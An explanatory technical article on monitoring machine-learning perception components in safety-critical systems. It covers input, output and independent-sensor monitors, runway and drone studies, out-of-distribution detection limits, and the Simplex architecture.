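# Monitoring a machine-learning component through its inputs, its outputs or independent sensors

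## What a monitor for a learned component has to detect

A learned component is a function within a larger system that is trained on data rather than programmed with explicit rules, such as the neural network that finds pedestrians in a car's camera image. Its wrong outputs have the same form as its correct ones, so an error may not be visible in the output itself. Engineers therefore often add a monitor, a separate function that checks during operation whether the system can rely on the learned component at that moment and raises an alarm if it cannot. The system's response to the alarm is called the fallback. A car may brake, an aircraft may abandon its landing, and either may hand over control to a simpler controller or a person.

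Monitors differ mainly in what they check. An input monitor checks the input or the operating conditions without using the component's output. An output monitor checks the output against predefined or learned criteria. An independent sensing channel uses separate sensors and processing to produce its own result, which the monitor compares with the component's output. An internal-state monitor reads the values inside a neural network while it computes.

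The running example is a neural network that finds the runway in images from a camera on a landing aircraft. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built and tested several monitors for this task in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. The network draws a box around the runway, and the landing system works out the aircraft's position from the runway's position in the image. An input monitor would check that the aircraft is on a normal approach in clear daylight and that the image resembles the training images. An output monitor would check the box, for instance that its proportions suit a runway and that it does not jump about between frames. An independent sensing channel would use satellite positioning and a stored map to work out where the runway should appear, so that this can be compared with the box.

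### Why testing before deployment is not enough

Trust in aircraft software is based on requirements. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Goodloe describes how engineers refine requirements into an "actionable specification", which states precisely what the program must do. Such a specification says that if condition ψ holds before the program runs, then condition φ holds when it stops. Testers then know what counts as a failure. They can also measure how much of the program their tests have exercised. For the most critical aircraft software, the DO-178C guidelines ask for tests in which every decision in the code, and every condition within a decision, takes every possible outcome.

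A learned component lacks both a full specification and a meaningful measure of test coverage. Goodloe asks what would constitute a specification of a hummingbird, other than many gigabytes of pictures. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by a working group from the aircraft, car and railway industries, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) try to specify "pedestrian". The dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", leaves out people in wheelchairs. "Person" includes them, but its dictionary definition is "human", which needs defining in turn. The working group concludes that the training data must count as part of the specification, which means that gaps in the data are gaps in the specification. As for test coverage, it is easy to choose test images that activate every neuron in a network, but Goodloe thinks the result is not very meaningful.

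Could a very large number of test images make up for this? Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey of the field, hold that camera images have too many dimensions for anyone to validate the complete range of operating conditions. Delseny and colleagues put a number on the problem with a standard result from statistical learning theory. With probability at least 1 − ε, the error rate in operation exceeds the error rate on the training data by no more than a margin δ, and an upper limit on that margin is

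$$\delta \le C_1\sqrt{\frac{VC}{N}} + C_2\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N}}$$

Here N is the number of training examples, VC measures the complexity of the model, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. For a network with a VC of 10⁵ and a margin of 10⁻⁵, the first term alone requires about 10¹⁵ examples. LARD, the data set behind the runway detector, has 12,212 training images. With that N, the same VC and C₁ set to one, the first term is nearly 3, which sets no limit on an error rate, since an error rate cannot exceed 1. Delseny and colleagues acknowledge that tighter bounds exist for some cases, so the figure reflects this method of proof more than networks in general. The result also assumes that the images in operation come from the same source as the training images, which is often in doubt.

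Even a well-established error rate per image would not be a measure of safety, because the number of failures per hour also depends on how often obstacles appear. Delseny and colleagues calculate that a detector that misses one obstacle in a thousand would fail 0.06 times per hour of driving in a city, with an obstacle every minute. The same detector would fail 0.001 times per hour in the countryside, with an obstacle every hour.

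A network's own confidence is a poor warning signal. Many classifiers end in a step called softmax, which rescales the raw scores so that they add up to one. The results look like probabilities, but Ferreira and colleagues point out that softmax only normalises the scores, and that networks can be wrong even when their scores are high. The runway detector reports only boxes that score above 0.695, yet about 13 per cent of the boxes it reported in the main test did not match the runway closely enough.

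### Doer and checker

The usual response is an arrangement that engineers call doer/checker, in which a complex function acts and a simpler one checks it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety cases (developers' structured arguments that a system is safe enough), say its purpose is to limit the parts of a system that need high trust. Nuclear power plants have long had protection systems of this kind. Engineers can verify a small, conventional checker by conventional means, and the doer can be opaque as long as the checker catches its dangerous mistakes. Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the checker in their worked example because a learned checker might be as hard to verify as the component it guards.

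An independent sensor works well when its readings can be used without further interpretation. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a mobile factory robot that must not collide with a human. The monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle detected by a laser, without needing to identify the obstacle. Emergency braking in a car is harder because the car should stop for a pedestrian but perhaps only slow down for a moving vehicle, and a simple laser signal is not enough to distinguish the two. Stopping for everything would make the car nearly useless. The raw pixels of a camera image are no help until they are interpreted, which is the learned component's job.

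The lack of a specification, which undermines testing, can also undermine monitoring. Goodloe says that a monitor can check that an autopilot stays inside a marked-out zone, but no monitor can check that a classifier has correctly recognised a Persian cat. The runway detector seems to fall between these two cases. The aircraft position derived from the detector's box is a set of numbers, so a rule can set limits for it. Checking that the box contains a runway seems more like checking that the classifier has recognised the cat.

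*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same tension affects performance. Learned components have "long-tail faults", meaning failures in rare situations, so designers pair them with monitors that they can verify, but the limited performance of those monitors then limits the whole system. The paper proposes letting the monitor use the learned component's outputs, which designs of this type normally forbid, and derives conditions under which this preserves the safety guarantee. How simple a monitor has to be is evidently still an open question.

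An alarm is also of little use without a decent fallback. In the simplex architecture, a common form of doer/checker, a decision block switches from the high-performance controller to a simpler one that engineers have verified more thoroughly. Ferreira and colleagues find this difficult to copy for perception, because the simpler controller also needs the locations of surrounding objects, and often only a learned component can supply them. Designers then fall back on a human driver, who may not react in time, or on emergency braking, which may be dangerous on a motorway. A landing aircraft usually has a better option, because it can climb away and try again. Bloomfield and colleagues would ask of any such design whether there is a safe and useful region of operation that engineers can describe and assure more easily than the learned component itself, and whether the monitor can detect a departure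 from that region early enough to act.

A monitor does not necessarily have to catch every wrong answer. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, observe that learned models seldom exceed 99 per cent accuracy, so at least one answer in a hundred is usually wrong. In their industrial experience, a single error rarely leads to an accident, because designers have already removed the points where one fault can bring down the system. Kaakai and Raffi worry more about an error that persists, because a second fault may occur before the first has cleared. During a landing, a misplaced box in one image may do no harm, but a box that stays on the taxiway for five seconds may do a great deal. This argument assumes that the rest of the aircraft has no single points of failure, which somebody has to establish for each design.

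### Three kinds of threat

Dario and colleagues sort the dangerous inputs that a monitor should detect into three kinds, according to where each lies relative to the network's training data and the conditions that engineers specified.

The operating domain is the stated set of conditions under which the component should work; the literature calls it the operational design domain, or ODD. For the runway detector, there are four conditions: the runway has distinctive markings, the whole runway is visible in the image, the scene is in clear daylight without fog or rain, and the aircraft is inside the approach cone of exactly one runway. To be inside the cone, the aircraft must be 0.08 to 3 nautical miles away along the track, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and at most 4 degrees off to either side, with further limits on roll, pitch and yaw. An image taken from an aircraft coming in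 6 degrees to the left is therefore outside the operating domain, even if the image is good.

An out-of-distribution input is unlike the component's training data, and it can occur well within the operating domain. The domain includes any marked runway, but the final training set showed 22. A desert airstrip on a clear day may meet every stated condition and still look unlike anything the network has processed. Researchers call it covariate shift when only the appearance changes, through sensor noise or unusual light, and semantic shift when the content itself is different. As examples of semantic shift, Ferreira and colleagues mention an overturned truck and, for a detector trained on summer pictures, people in winter coats.

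An in-distribution error is a wrong answer to an input that resembles the training data. For example, on a clear day, with a runway much like those in the training set, the network might put its box around a taxiway instead. Dario and colleagues say that engineers can rarely find out why such errors happen. One known source is the adversarial attack, a deliberate change to the image that misleads the network but that a person would not notice. In-distribution errors are hard for an input monitor to detect because the flight conditions and the image may both look normal.

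In practice, the sorting also depends on what the monitor can measure. An aircraft in fog is outside the operating domain because fog violates one of the domain's four conditions. But LARD records the aircraft's position and attitude, not the weather, so the domain monitor in the experiment could check only the approach cone. Another monitor had to detect fog, by comparing image properties such as brightness with those of the training images.

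### Operating domain, training data and model scope

Dario and colleagues use a further term, model scope, for the set of inputs on which a particular trained model gives acceptable answers. Neither the operating domain nor the training data determines whether a given image is in that set, and another network will have a different scope even if it learned from the same images. Model scope is a theoretical notion, since finding its boundary would require the true answer for every possible image.

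In their idealised diagram, the training distribution lies wholly inside the operating domain. The model scope also lies inside the domain, but only partly within the training distribution. The actual LARD training set did not match the operating domain. Only 7,868 of its 12,212 images, about 64 per cent, fell within the approach cone, and the researchers discarded the rest before training.

The following cases are invented, but each combination can occur.

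| Situation | In operating domain | Resembles training data | Network correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day, familiar kind of runway, box on the runway | yes | yes | yes |
| Clear day, familiar kind of runway, box on the taxiway | yes | yes | no |
| Clear day, desert airstrip, box on the runway | yes | no | yes |
| Clear day, desert airstrip, no box | yes | no | no |
| Approach 6 degrees off to the side, box on the runway | no | perhaps | yes |
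| Thick fog, no box | no | no | no |

A monitor that rejects every unfamiliar picture would make the aircraft abort its landing at the desert airstrip even when the network had found the runway, and it would accept the box on the taxiway. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that researchers should grade monitors on the wrong answers they catch rather than the unfamiliar inputs they catch. Dario and colleagues, whose paper shares three authors with the survey, grade all their monitors this way. As a precaution, they still keep a separate role for monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs, because nobody should rely on a network outside the range of its training.

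### How published classifications sort the monitors

Dario and colleagues classify monitors by the threat each one addresses. Ferreira and colleagues classify them by where in the system they take their signal. Bloomfield and colleagues, who come from safety-case work, distinguish environment, health and behaviour monitors. The schemes correspond roughly as follows.

| Design | Dario and colleagues | Ferreira and colleagues | Bloomfield and colleagues |
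|---|---|---|---|
| Input monitor | operating-domain monitor; out-of-distribution monitor | monitoring of inputs | environment monitor |
| Internal-state monitor | out-of-model-scope monitor | monitoring of internal layers | health monitor |
| Output monitor | out-of-model-scope monitor | monitoring of outputs | behaviour monitor |
| Independent sensing channel | no class of its own | external sensors | no class of its own |

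The fit is loose, and the same method can be classified in three different ways. One example is a network that learns to report a confidence value along with its answer. Bloomfield and colleagues count this as an environment monitor, because low confidence can indicate that the system has left the situations it trained on. Ferreira and colleagues call it an internal mechanism, a category they keep separate from all external monitors, because the model itself produces the value. Dario and colleagues class it as an out-of-model-scope monitor, like anything else that reads the network's layers or outputs, because such a signal mixes the input with the network's interpretation of it. It is therefore unclear from an alarm whether the picture was strange or the network misread an ordinary one.

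Independent sensing has its own row here because only the survey treats it as a class. In the other two works, Bloomfield and colleagues mention comparing a distance measured by laser with one from a stereo camera, and Dario and colleagues mention redundant observation as a traditional technique that becomes difficult for computer vision tasks.

Classifying monitors by sensor would not help much either, because two different designs can use the same sensor. In the runway experiment, the domain monitor checks that the aircraft is inside the approach cone. It uses the aircraft's position, which a GPS-like sensor could supply in flight, and its attitude, which could come from inertial sensors. It does not use the network's box, so it would not detect that the network had boxed the taxiway. A computer can also use the same GPS position, together with the attitude and the known location of the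 runway, to project where the runway should appear in the image. Comparing that projection with the network's box would reveal the mistake. An aircraft might well use its GPS for both purposes, and a GPS fault could then cause errors in both monitors at once. Bloomfield and colleagues list a shared GPS among the common causes that can undermine a sensor and its guard together.

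## Checking inputs against the operating domain

An input monitor can raise an alarm before the learned component produces an answer. In the runway system, Dario and colleagues put the domain monitor first, so an image taken outside the approach cone never reaches the network. Such a monitor may also give advance warning, because position, height and speed change gradually. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes monitors that predict, from a sequence of observations, whether a system is about to leave its operating domain.

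An input monitor can also work without access to the network, which matters when a supplier delivers the component as a sealed product. It does not need the true answers either. According to *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026), true answers usually arrive late or not at all in deployed systems, so accuracy can fall for a long time before anyone notices.

The best argument for input monitors is probably that the simplest ones are ordinary software. A rule that compares six measurements with fixed limits is fully specified, unlike the network, and testers can make every comparison come out both true and false. Dario and colleagues therefore think rule-based domain monitors can be verified and certified.

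### Rules on measured conditions

For each image, the runway monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits of the approach cone.

| Measurement | Accepted range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the track | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | 2.2 to 3.8 degrees of descent |
| Lateral path angle | −4 to 4 degrees |
| Roll | −10 to 10 degrees |
| Pitch | −8 to 0 degrees |
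| Yaw | −10 to 10 degrees |

The monitor accepts the image only if all six values lie within their ranges. Because the position limits are mostly angles, the permitted corridor narrows towards the runway. Four degrees to the side is roughly 390 metres at 3 nautical miles, but only about 10 metres at 0.08 nautical miles.

In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) at the German Aerospace Center applied the same idea to a future air taxi and tested it on a drone. Their learned component detects people on the landing pad, and the aircraft must not begin landing if anyone is there. They separate the conditions in which the aircraft may fly from the narrower conditions in which the component should work.

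| Condition | Aircraft | Learned component |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | −45 to 45 degrees | −10 to 10 degrees |

The team chose the component's ranges from the available training data and engineering judgement. People occupy fewer pixels when the drone flies higher, its motion blurs the image at high speed, and a tilted camera changes a person's outline.

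Even simple rules can need measurements that are not directly available. The drone's satellite receiver gives the height above a mathematical model of the Earth's surface, so the monitor has to subtract the ground elevation, which it takes from a map. An error in the map would shift the height limits without triggering an alarm. Other rules stand in for conditions that are hard to measure directly. The team used a geofence, a virtual boundary, to keep the drone over a small part of an airfield where they could rely on a uniform background, so checking the drone's position partly replaced checking what the images contained. Outside the boundary, grass, trees, cars and houses would have entered the images.

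The team made twelve flights, all but the first over mannequins. It deliberately flew several outside the component's limits, for example at a height of 80 metres or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees. The team labelled 587 randomly chosen images by hand. In all these images, the component found 51 per cent of the mannequins, and 74 per cent of its boxes were correct. When the team left out the images from outside the domain, the figures rose to 87 and 96 per cent. That is a large improvement from limiting three quantities, but its size partly depends on how many flights the team made in poor conditions. The figures do not show how many correct detections the rules would have discarded. Within the domain, the component still missed 13 per cent of the mannequins, and a domain monitor raises no alarm for those.

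### Image statistics

Limits on height and position do not protect against a dirty lens, so Torens and colleagues compute four numbers from each image, each scaled to between 0 and 1.

- Brightness is the average pixel value of the greyscale image, divided by 255.
- Saturation is the average strength of the colours, also divided by 255. Haze tends to lower it.
- Entropy measures how widely the grey values are spread, and serves as a substitute for contrast.
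- Edge amount is the share of pixels that reach a value of at least 25 after a Laplace filter, which responds to abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

If p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{i=0}^{255} p(i)\,\log_2 p(i)$$

and dividing by its maximum, 8, brings it into the range from 0 to 1.

The team computes these numbers for every training image. For each property, they fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, and choose a quantile beyond which the training data are too sparse to justify trusting the network. Dario and colleagues built their runway monitor the same way and give 1 per cent as an example quantile. Their monitor rejects an image if any of the four values falls outside its range.

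The four tests add up. If each one rejects 1 per cent of the training images at either end of its range, together they reject between 2 and 8 per cent of the training images, depending on how far the rejections overlap. Separate tests can also miss an unusual combination of individually normal values, such as a bright image with rather few edges. For this, Torens and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance,

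$$D = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

where x holds the four values of the new image, μ holds their averages over the training images, and Σ describes how the values vary together. The designer still has to choose a cut-off. A stricter one should improve the accuracy of the answers that remain, but it leaves the system without an answer more often.

The team imitated a sensor fault on the last flight by sticking three layers of transparent tape over the lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, so they would have missed the fault. The edge amount never exceeded 0.01 with the tape and never fell below 0.1 without it, so any limit between those values would have separated the two groups. The test covered only one kind of fault on one camera. The team chose the four statistics by interviewing experts on environment perception, so the monitor is likely to cover the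 faults that experts think of. None of the statistics describes the content of the scene, so a lorry parked on the runway may leave them almost unchanged.

### Learned novelty scores

To detect unusual content, a monitor needs some model of what the training images usually contain. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a variational autoencoder for this. It consists of an encoder, which compresses an image into a short code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that code. Because the autoencoder has learned only from the training images, it should rebuild similar images well and unusual ones badly. The novelty score α is the squared difference between the image z and its reconstruction z′:

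$$\alpha = \lVert z - z' \rVert^2$$

A raw score of this kind has no natural threshold. Cai and Koutsoukos obtain one through conformal prediction, which ranks the new score among the scores of known images. They set aside n calibration images that the autoencoder did not train on and compute their scores α₁ to αₙ. The p-value of a new image is the share of calibration images that score at least as high:

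$$p = \frac{|\{\,i : \alpha_i \ge \alpha\,\}|}{n}$$

If 8 out of 1,000 calibration images score at least as high as a new image, the new image's p-value is 0.008. For images from the same source as the calibration images, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 1 per cent fall below 0.01. With a camera running at 20 frames per second, an alarm threshold of 0.01 would therefore produce a false alarm every five seconds on average.

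The remedy is to combine the evidence from many p-values:

$$M^{\varepsilon} = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \varepsilon\, p_i^{\,\varepsilon-1}, \qquad M = \int_0^1 M^{\varepsilon}\, d\varepsilon$$

ε, a number between 0 and 1, determines how strongly the product reacts to small p-values, and the integral averages over all values of ε. With ε at 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 contributes a factor of 5, a p-value of 0.25 a factor of 1, and a p-value of 1 a factor of 0.5. Three frames in a row with a p-value of 0.01 multiply the product by 125, but the effect of a single such frame soon fades if ordinary frames follow. As long as the images are ordinary, each factor averages exactly 1, so the product has no tendency to grow. It is then a process called a martingale, and the probability that it ever reaches a threshold λ is at most 1/λ. A threshold of 100 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 1 per cent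 for the whole monitored stream, as *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains.

This guarantee assumes that the images are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Video violates the assumption, because successive frames are nearly alike. A runway that looks slightly unusual, but that the network handles perfectly well, would give a long series of small p-values. Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes two ways around this. In the first, the autoencoder generates N different reconstructions of a single frame, and the monitor computes a value Mₜ from their p-values. It then keeps a running sum,

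$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + M_{t-1} - \delta)$$

where δ stops the sum from creeping upwards in ordinary conditions. The monitor raises an alarm when the sum passes a set limit. The second way uses a different network, which gives only one score per frame, and computes M over a sliding window of the last N frames.

Neither method fully restores the guarantee. All N reconstructions come from the same frame, so one odd but harmless frame can lower all their p-values together. For the sliding window, Koutsoukos acknowledges that the p-values may not be independent. Designers tune the alarm limit on data, so they have to measure the finished monitor's false-alarm rate.

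M tends to shrink during a long uneventful period, and it then needs time to recover when conditions change. The software described in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* can restart the calculation at intervals, which makes it more sensitive to late changes. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* examines a recent variant with a setting whose best value depends on how long ordinary conditions will last, which nobody knows in advance. The paper proposes a version without that setting.

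Cai and Koutsoukos tested their monitors in a driving simulator, on an emergency braking system whose learned component estimates the distance to an obstacle. The component was trained on images with little or no rain, and the monitors had to detect heavier rain. They did so in less than a second, with very few false alarms. But at the simulated speeds of 90 to 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels 25 to 28 metres in a second, and the obstacle was only about 100 metres away at the start.

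A test on airport photographs was harder. Koutsoukos trained a monitor on pictures of aircraft and ground vehicles and treated people as the unknown class. The area under the ROC curve was about 0.85, meaning a randomly chosen picture of a person scored higher than a randomly chosen familiar picture about 85 per cent of the time. That leaves considerable room for error if the monitor is needed to detect a person standing in front of an aircraft.

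Autoencoders also reproduce fine detail poorly, including detail that doesn't affect the component's answer. Koutsoukos therefore multiplies the reconstruction error by a saliency map, which marks the parts of the image that influence that answer. Because the map comes from the monitored component, the monitor is less independent and may miss what the component misses.

### Translating a domain into images

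Engineers usually describe an operating domain by physical conditions such as distances, angles and weather, but the network receives pixels. The images used for training can therefore easily fail to match the stated domain. In the runway data, more than a third of the images came from outside the landing cone, and Dario and colleagues discarded them. If they had kept those images, a monitor based on the training data would have learned to classify views from outside the cone as familiar.

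Separate limits for each quantity also describe the operating domain crudely. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) definition quoted by Torens and colleagues allows the range of one parameter to depend on another. For instance, motion blur depends on speed in relation to height, so a drone flying at 10 metres per second may take sharp images from 50 metres and blurred ones from 20, but the limits in Torens and colleagues' table permit both heights at that speed.

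*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes the operating domain in terms of data. As Torens and colleagues summarise it, the scheme distinguishes nominal data from outliers, edge cases and novelties, among other categories. These categories help developers decide which data to collect and test, but someone still has to define the boundaries between them.

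Even a correctly stated domain can differ from what the network has learned. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates this with a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the detector may not learn the sign from so few training images. It may also fail to learn a sign because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. A monitor that checks whether the car is in Europe would help only with the Chinese sign.

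Dario and colleagues argue that engineers often choose machine learning because they cannot write down a full specification, so it may be unrealistic to expect them to describe the domain completely for the same task. Limits on height and speed are still useful, but they describe the conditions in which the camera took the image better than they describe the image itself.

### Familiar inputs and wrong answers

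All these methods assume that the component can be trusted when its input is familiar. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested that assumption by asking how many errors would remain if a monitor could recognise unfamiliar inputs perfectly.

The researchers used three collections of small images, two of everyday objects and one of house numbers, and combined each with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three sets contained objects of unknown classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks. With two network designs, this made 54 scenarios. They knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a perfect detector by rejecting those and accepting the rest.

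Even the perfect detector missed errors, because the network also gave wrong answers to familiar images. When the unfamiliar images showed unknown classes, the detector caught less than 93 per cent of the network's errors in the median scenario, and it did worse on altered images and adversarial attacks. It also rejected correct answers. Brightening test images by a factor of three reduced one network's accuracy from 94 to 55 per cent, so a detector that rejected every brightened image would discard a correct answer more than half the time.

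The 93 per cent probably makes the detector look more useful than it would be in practice, because unfamiliar images were plentiful in these tests. If only one image in a hundred showed an unknown class, and the network got 6.3 per cent of familiar images wrong, as that network did before the brightening, then among 10,000 images the 100 unfamiliar ones would cause 100 errors and the 9,900 familiar ones about 624. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch only 14 per cent of those 724 errors. Such a monitor can remove less of the total risk when unfamiliar inputs are rarer.

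Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that their ranking changed with the test. The monitor that looked most cautious when they counted errors caught did not stand out when they counted unfamiliar images caught. A developer who chose a monitor by its score for unfamiliar images could therefore choose the wrong one. The experiments used small images and simple classification, so the percentages are weak evidence about runways or roads. On any task, though, even a perfect novelty detector will accept familiar inputs that the network gets wrong.

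Later work has largely accepted this. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) judges monitors by the wrong answers they reject, whether or not the input is familiar, and notes that even the training data often contain images the network misclassifies. For vision-based landing, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes images that look valid at pixel level and lead to a confident answer, although the network has not picked up the features it normally relies on. The paper proposes checking for those features inside the network, which an input monitor cannot do.

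There is also a constructive answer, which is to train an input monitor on the component's actual performance. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, do this for a classifier of road signs. They begin with clear images and degrade them artificially. To add haze, for example, they mix each pixel x with a haze colour C:

$$x' = (1-\epsilon)\,x + \epsilon\, C$$

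Here ϵ runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (an image filled with haze). They combine haze and blur at several strengths and measure the classifier's accuracy on each set of images. In their example, accuracy above 70 per cent allows normal driving, 40 to 70 per cent calls for a lower top speed, and below 40 per cent ends autonomous driving. They label each image according to its set's accuracy and train a second network to predict the label from the image.

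Unlike a pure novelty detector, Vardal and colleagues' monitor can tolerate unfamiliar but harmless haze. However, it misses classifier errors on in-distribution images, because each label describes a whole set of images. A clear image that the classifier misreads therefore still carries the label for normal driving.

### Theoretical limits on detecting the unfamiliar

Learning theory gives only qualified support for the idea that, with enough training data, a monitor can recognise unfamiliar inputs reliably. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) prove several impossibility theorems, but note that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice.

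Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, ask which assumptions would make the task possible. In their setting, the learning algorithm receives only familiar examples and must produce a rule that separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. If a share q of the inputs in operation is unfamiliar, the error rate of the rule is

$$R = (1-q)\,R_{in} + q\,R_{out}$$

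where R_in is the share of familiar inputs that the rule rejects and R_out is the share of unfamiliar inputs that it accepts.

No algorithm can guarantee a low error rate in separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs if it knows only that the two sets do not overlap. Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many boundaries between them, so the examples cannot determine the correct one. A guarantee is possible if there is a known minimum distance between every familiar and every unfamiliar input. The algorithm can then accept only inputs that lie within that distance of a training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, but it may reject many familiar ones until the examples cover the whole space.

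Garov and Chaudhuri show that, with such a minimum distance, one can determine in advance how many examples are enough if the familiar inputs occupy a region of known, limited size. Without that limit, the algorithm still succeeds eventually, but no single number of examples is enough for every case. This matters to a manufacturer, who has to convince a regulator that the training data are sufficient.

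The assumption of a minimum distance is plausible when the unfamiliar input is a different kind of object, but much less plausible for fog, which thickens gradually from a light haze that the network handles well. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may perform better than the theorems imply because real data are better behaved than the worst case. The theorems therefore limit what anyone can guarantee about a detector more than how well it may perform in practice. They also concern only the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so even a detector that drew this boundary perfectly would not eliminate the errors that Guérin and colleagues counted.

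### Rejection as a precaution

Guérin, Delmas and Guiochet criticised novelty detection as a test of safety, but they later worked with Dario on the runway study, which uses a separate monitor for unfamiliar images. The two positions are compatible. Developers measure a network's error rate on test images, and the result justifies trusting the network only on similar images. The network may correctly box the runway at a desert airstrip unlike any in its training data, but nobody has good evidence beforehand that it will. Hodge and colleagues similarly say that a safety claim holds only for the operating domain in which developers have argued for it. On this view, an alarm at the airstrip is reasonable given the evidence available, even though an evaluation counts it as a false alarm.

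Dario and colleagues add that badly corrupted images are rare in practice, so rejecting many of them is acceptable. This argument depends on the monitor rarely rejecting other images. In their experiment, the image-statistics monitor rejected 15 per cent of the ordinary test images even though the network's outputs for them were correct. An aircraft that regularly served the desert airstrip would also encounter the unfamiliar scene on every approach.

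The precaution also assumes that rejection is safe. Torens and colleagues discuss this for false detections of people on the landing pad, and their reasoning applies equally to false alarms from a monitor. An unnecessary abort does no immediate harm if the air taxi can hover, divert or call on a pilot. But repeated aborts could use up these options, and an attacker might cause aborts deliberately, possibly at several sites at once. Precaution therefore seems best justified when a function has a safe fallback that can be used repeatedly, as when an aircraft has enough fuel to go around.

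### Floodwater, smoke and reduced visibility

In 2026 Waymo issued a recall over robotaxis entering floodwater, and Zoox issued one over robotaxis entering smoke. A US investigation concerns how Tesla's driving software performs in reduced visibility. A written operating domain can exclude these conditions in a few words, but a car has to recognise them while driving.

The three methods are not equally suited to the task. Thick smoke lowers contrast and removes edges, so image statistics should respond to it once it fills the view. A plume further ahead occupies only a small part of the image and may hardly change the averages. Floodwater is harder to detect, because a photograph of a flooded street can be bright, sharp and colourful. The component that detects cars and pedestrians may also be correct that none are in the way. A rule could close certain streets during a flood warning, much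 as the geofence confined the drone, but it would depend on the accuracy of the warning and the map.

In these cases, the outcome alone does not show whether the fault lay in input monitoring or elsewhere. A robotaxi might enter floodwater because its developers left flooding out of the domain description, because no monitor checked for it, because a monitor missed the water, or because the alarm came too late for the car to stop. The first fault calls for a better specification, the next two for better detection, and the last for an earlier alarm or a different fallback.

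The fallback also differs between the vehicles. If a driver supervises the software, an alarm has to leave the driver enough time to take over. A driverless robotaxi has to stop or find another route, and stopping in smoke may be dangerous. Smoke over a whole district could also trigger alarms in many robotaxis at once, so a fallback that works for one car may not work for a fleet.

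## Checking outputs against set criteria

An output monitor checks the value that the rest of the system is about to act on. For the runway detector, this is the box or the aircraft position derived from it. A 150-metre position error is equally dangerous whether it comes from fog, a dirty lens, a gap in the training data, a deliberate attack or a faulty memory chip, and one rule that rejects the misplaced box covers all these causes. The rule also covers cases where the network gets a clear, familiar image wrong, which an input monitor would accept.

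The same rule does not interfere when the component handles an unusual input correctly. At the desert airstrip, a novelty detector would make the aircraft go around, but an output monitor would accept a well-placed box. Ferreira and colleagues see an inherent benefit in output monitoring because it examines exactly what the decision-making part of the system receives. They add that the final output contains less detail than the network's earlier layers, so the monitor usually needs extra context.

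A rule about outputs also requires no knowledge of how the component works. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, argue that the component can therefore keep learning in service, whereas a monitor built from the training images may need rebuilding after every change. However, they write that "the smartness of the AI is limited by the monitor", because the monitor discards every answer outside its rule, including answers that are better than a conventional algorithm's.

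The form of the rule depends on the kind of output. A command, such as a steering angle, a thrust setting or a drug dose, changes the state of a physical system, and engineers can often calculate the change in advance. A perception result, such as a bounding box, a label or a distance, describes the world, so the monitor needs a way to check whether the description is true.

### Commands and the Simplex arrangement

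The simplest criterion for a command is a fixed limit, such as a maximum dose per hour. Fixed limits are crude, because full throttle is harmless on an empty road but dangerous ten metres behind a lorry. The Simplex architecture, developed in the 1990s, instead checks the state that a command would lead to. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) names machine learning as one reason the architecture is becoming more important.

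The Simplex decision module switches between the learned controller and a verified backup, called the safety controller, based on two sets of states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines admissible states as those that satisfy all safety constraints and operating limits. Recoverable states are admissible states from which the safety controller can keep the system within the recoverable set from then on.

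1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module works out which states the system could reach before the next cycle.
3. If all of them are recoverable, the command goes through.
4. If any of them is not, the safety controller takes over while the current state is still recoverable.
5. Once the system is well inside the recoverable set again, the decision module can return control to the learned controller.

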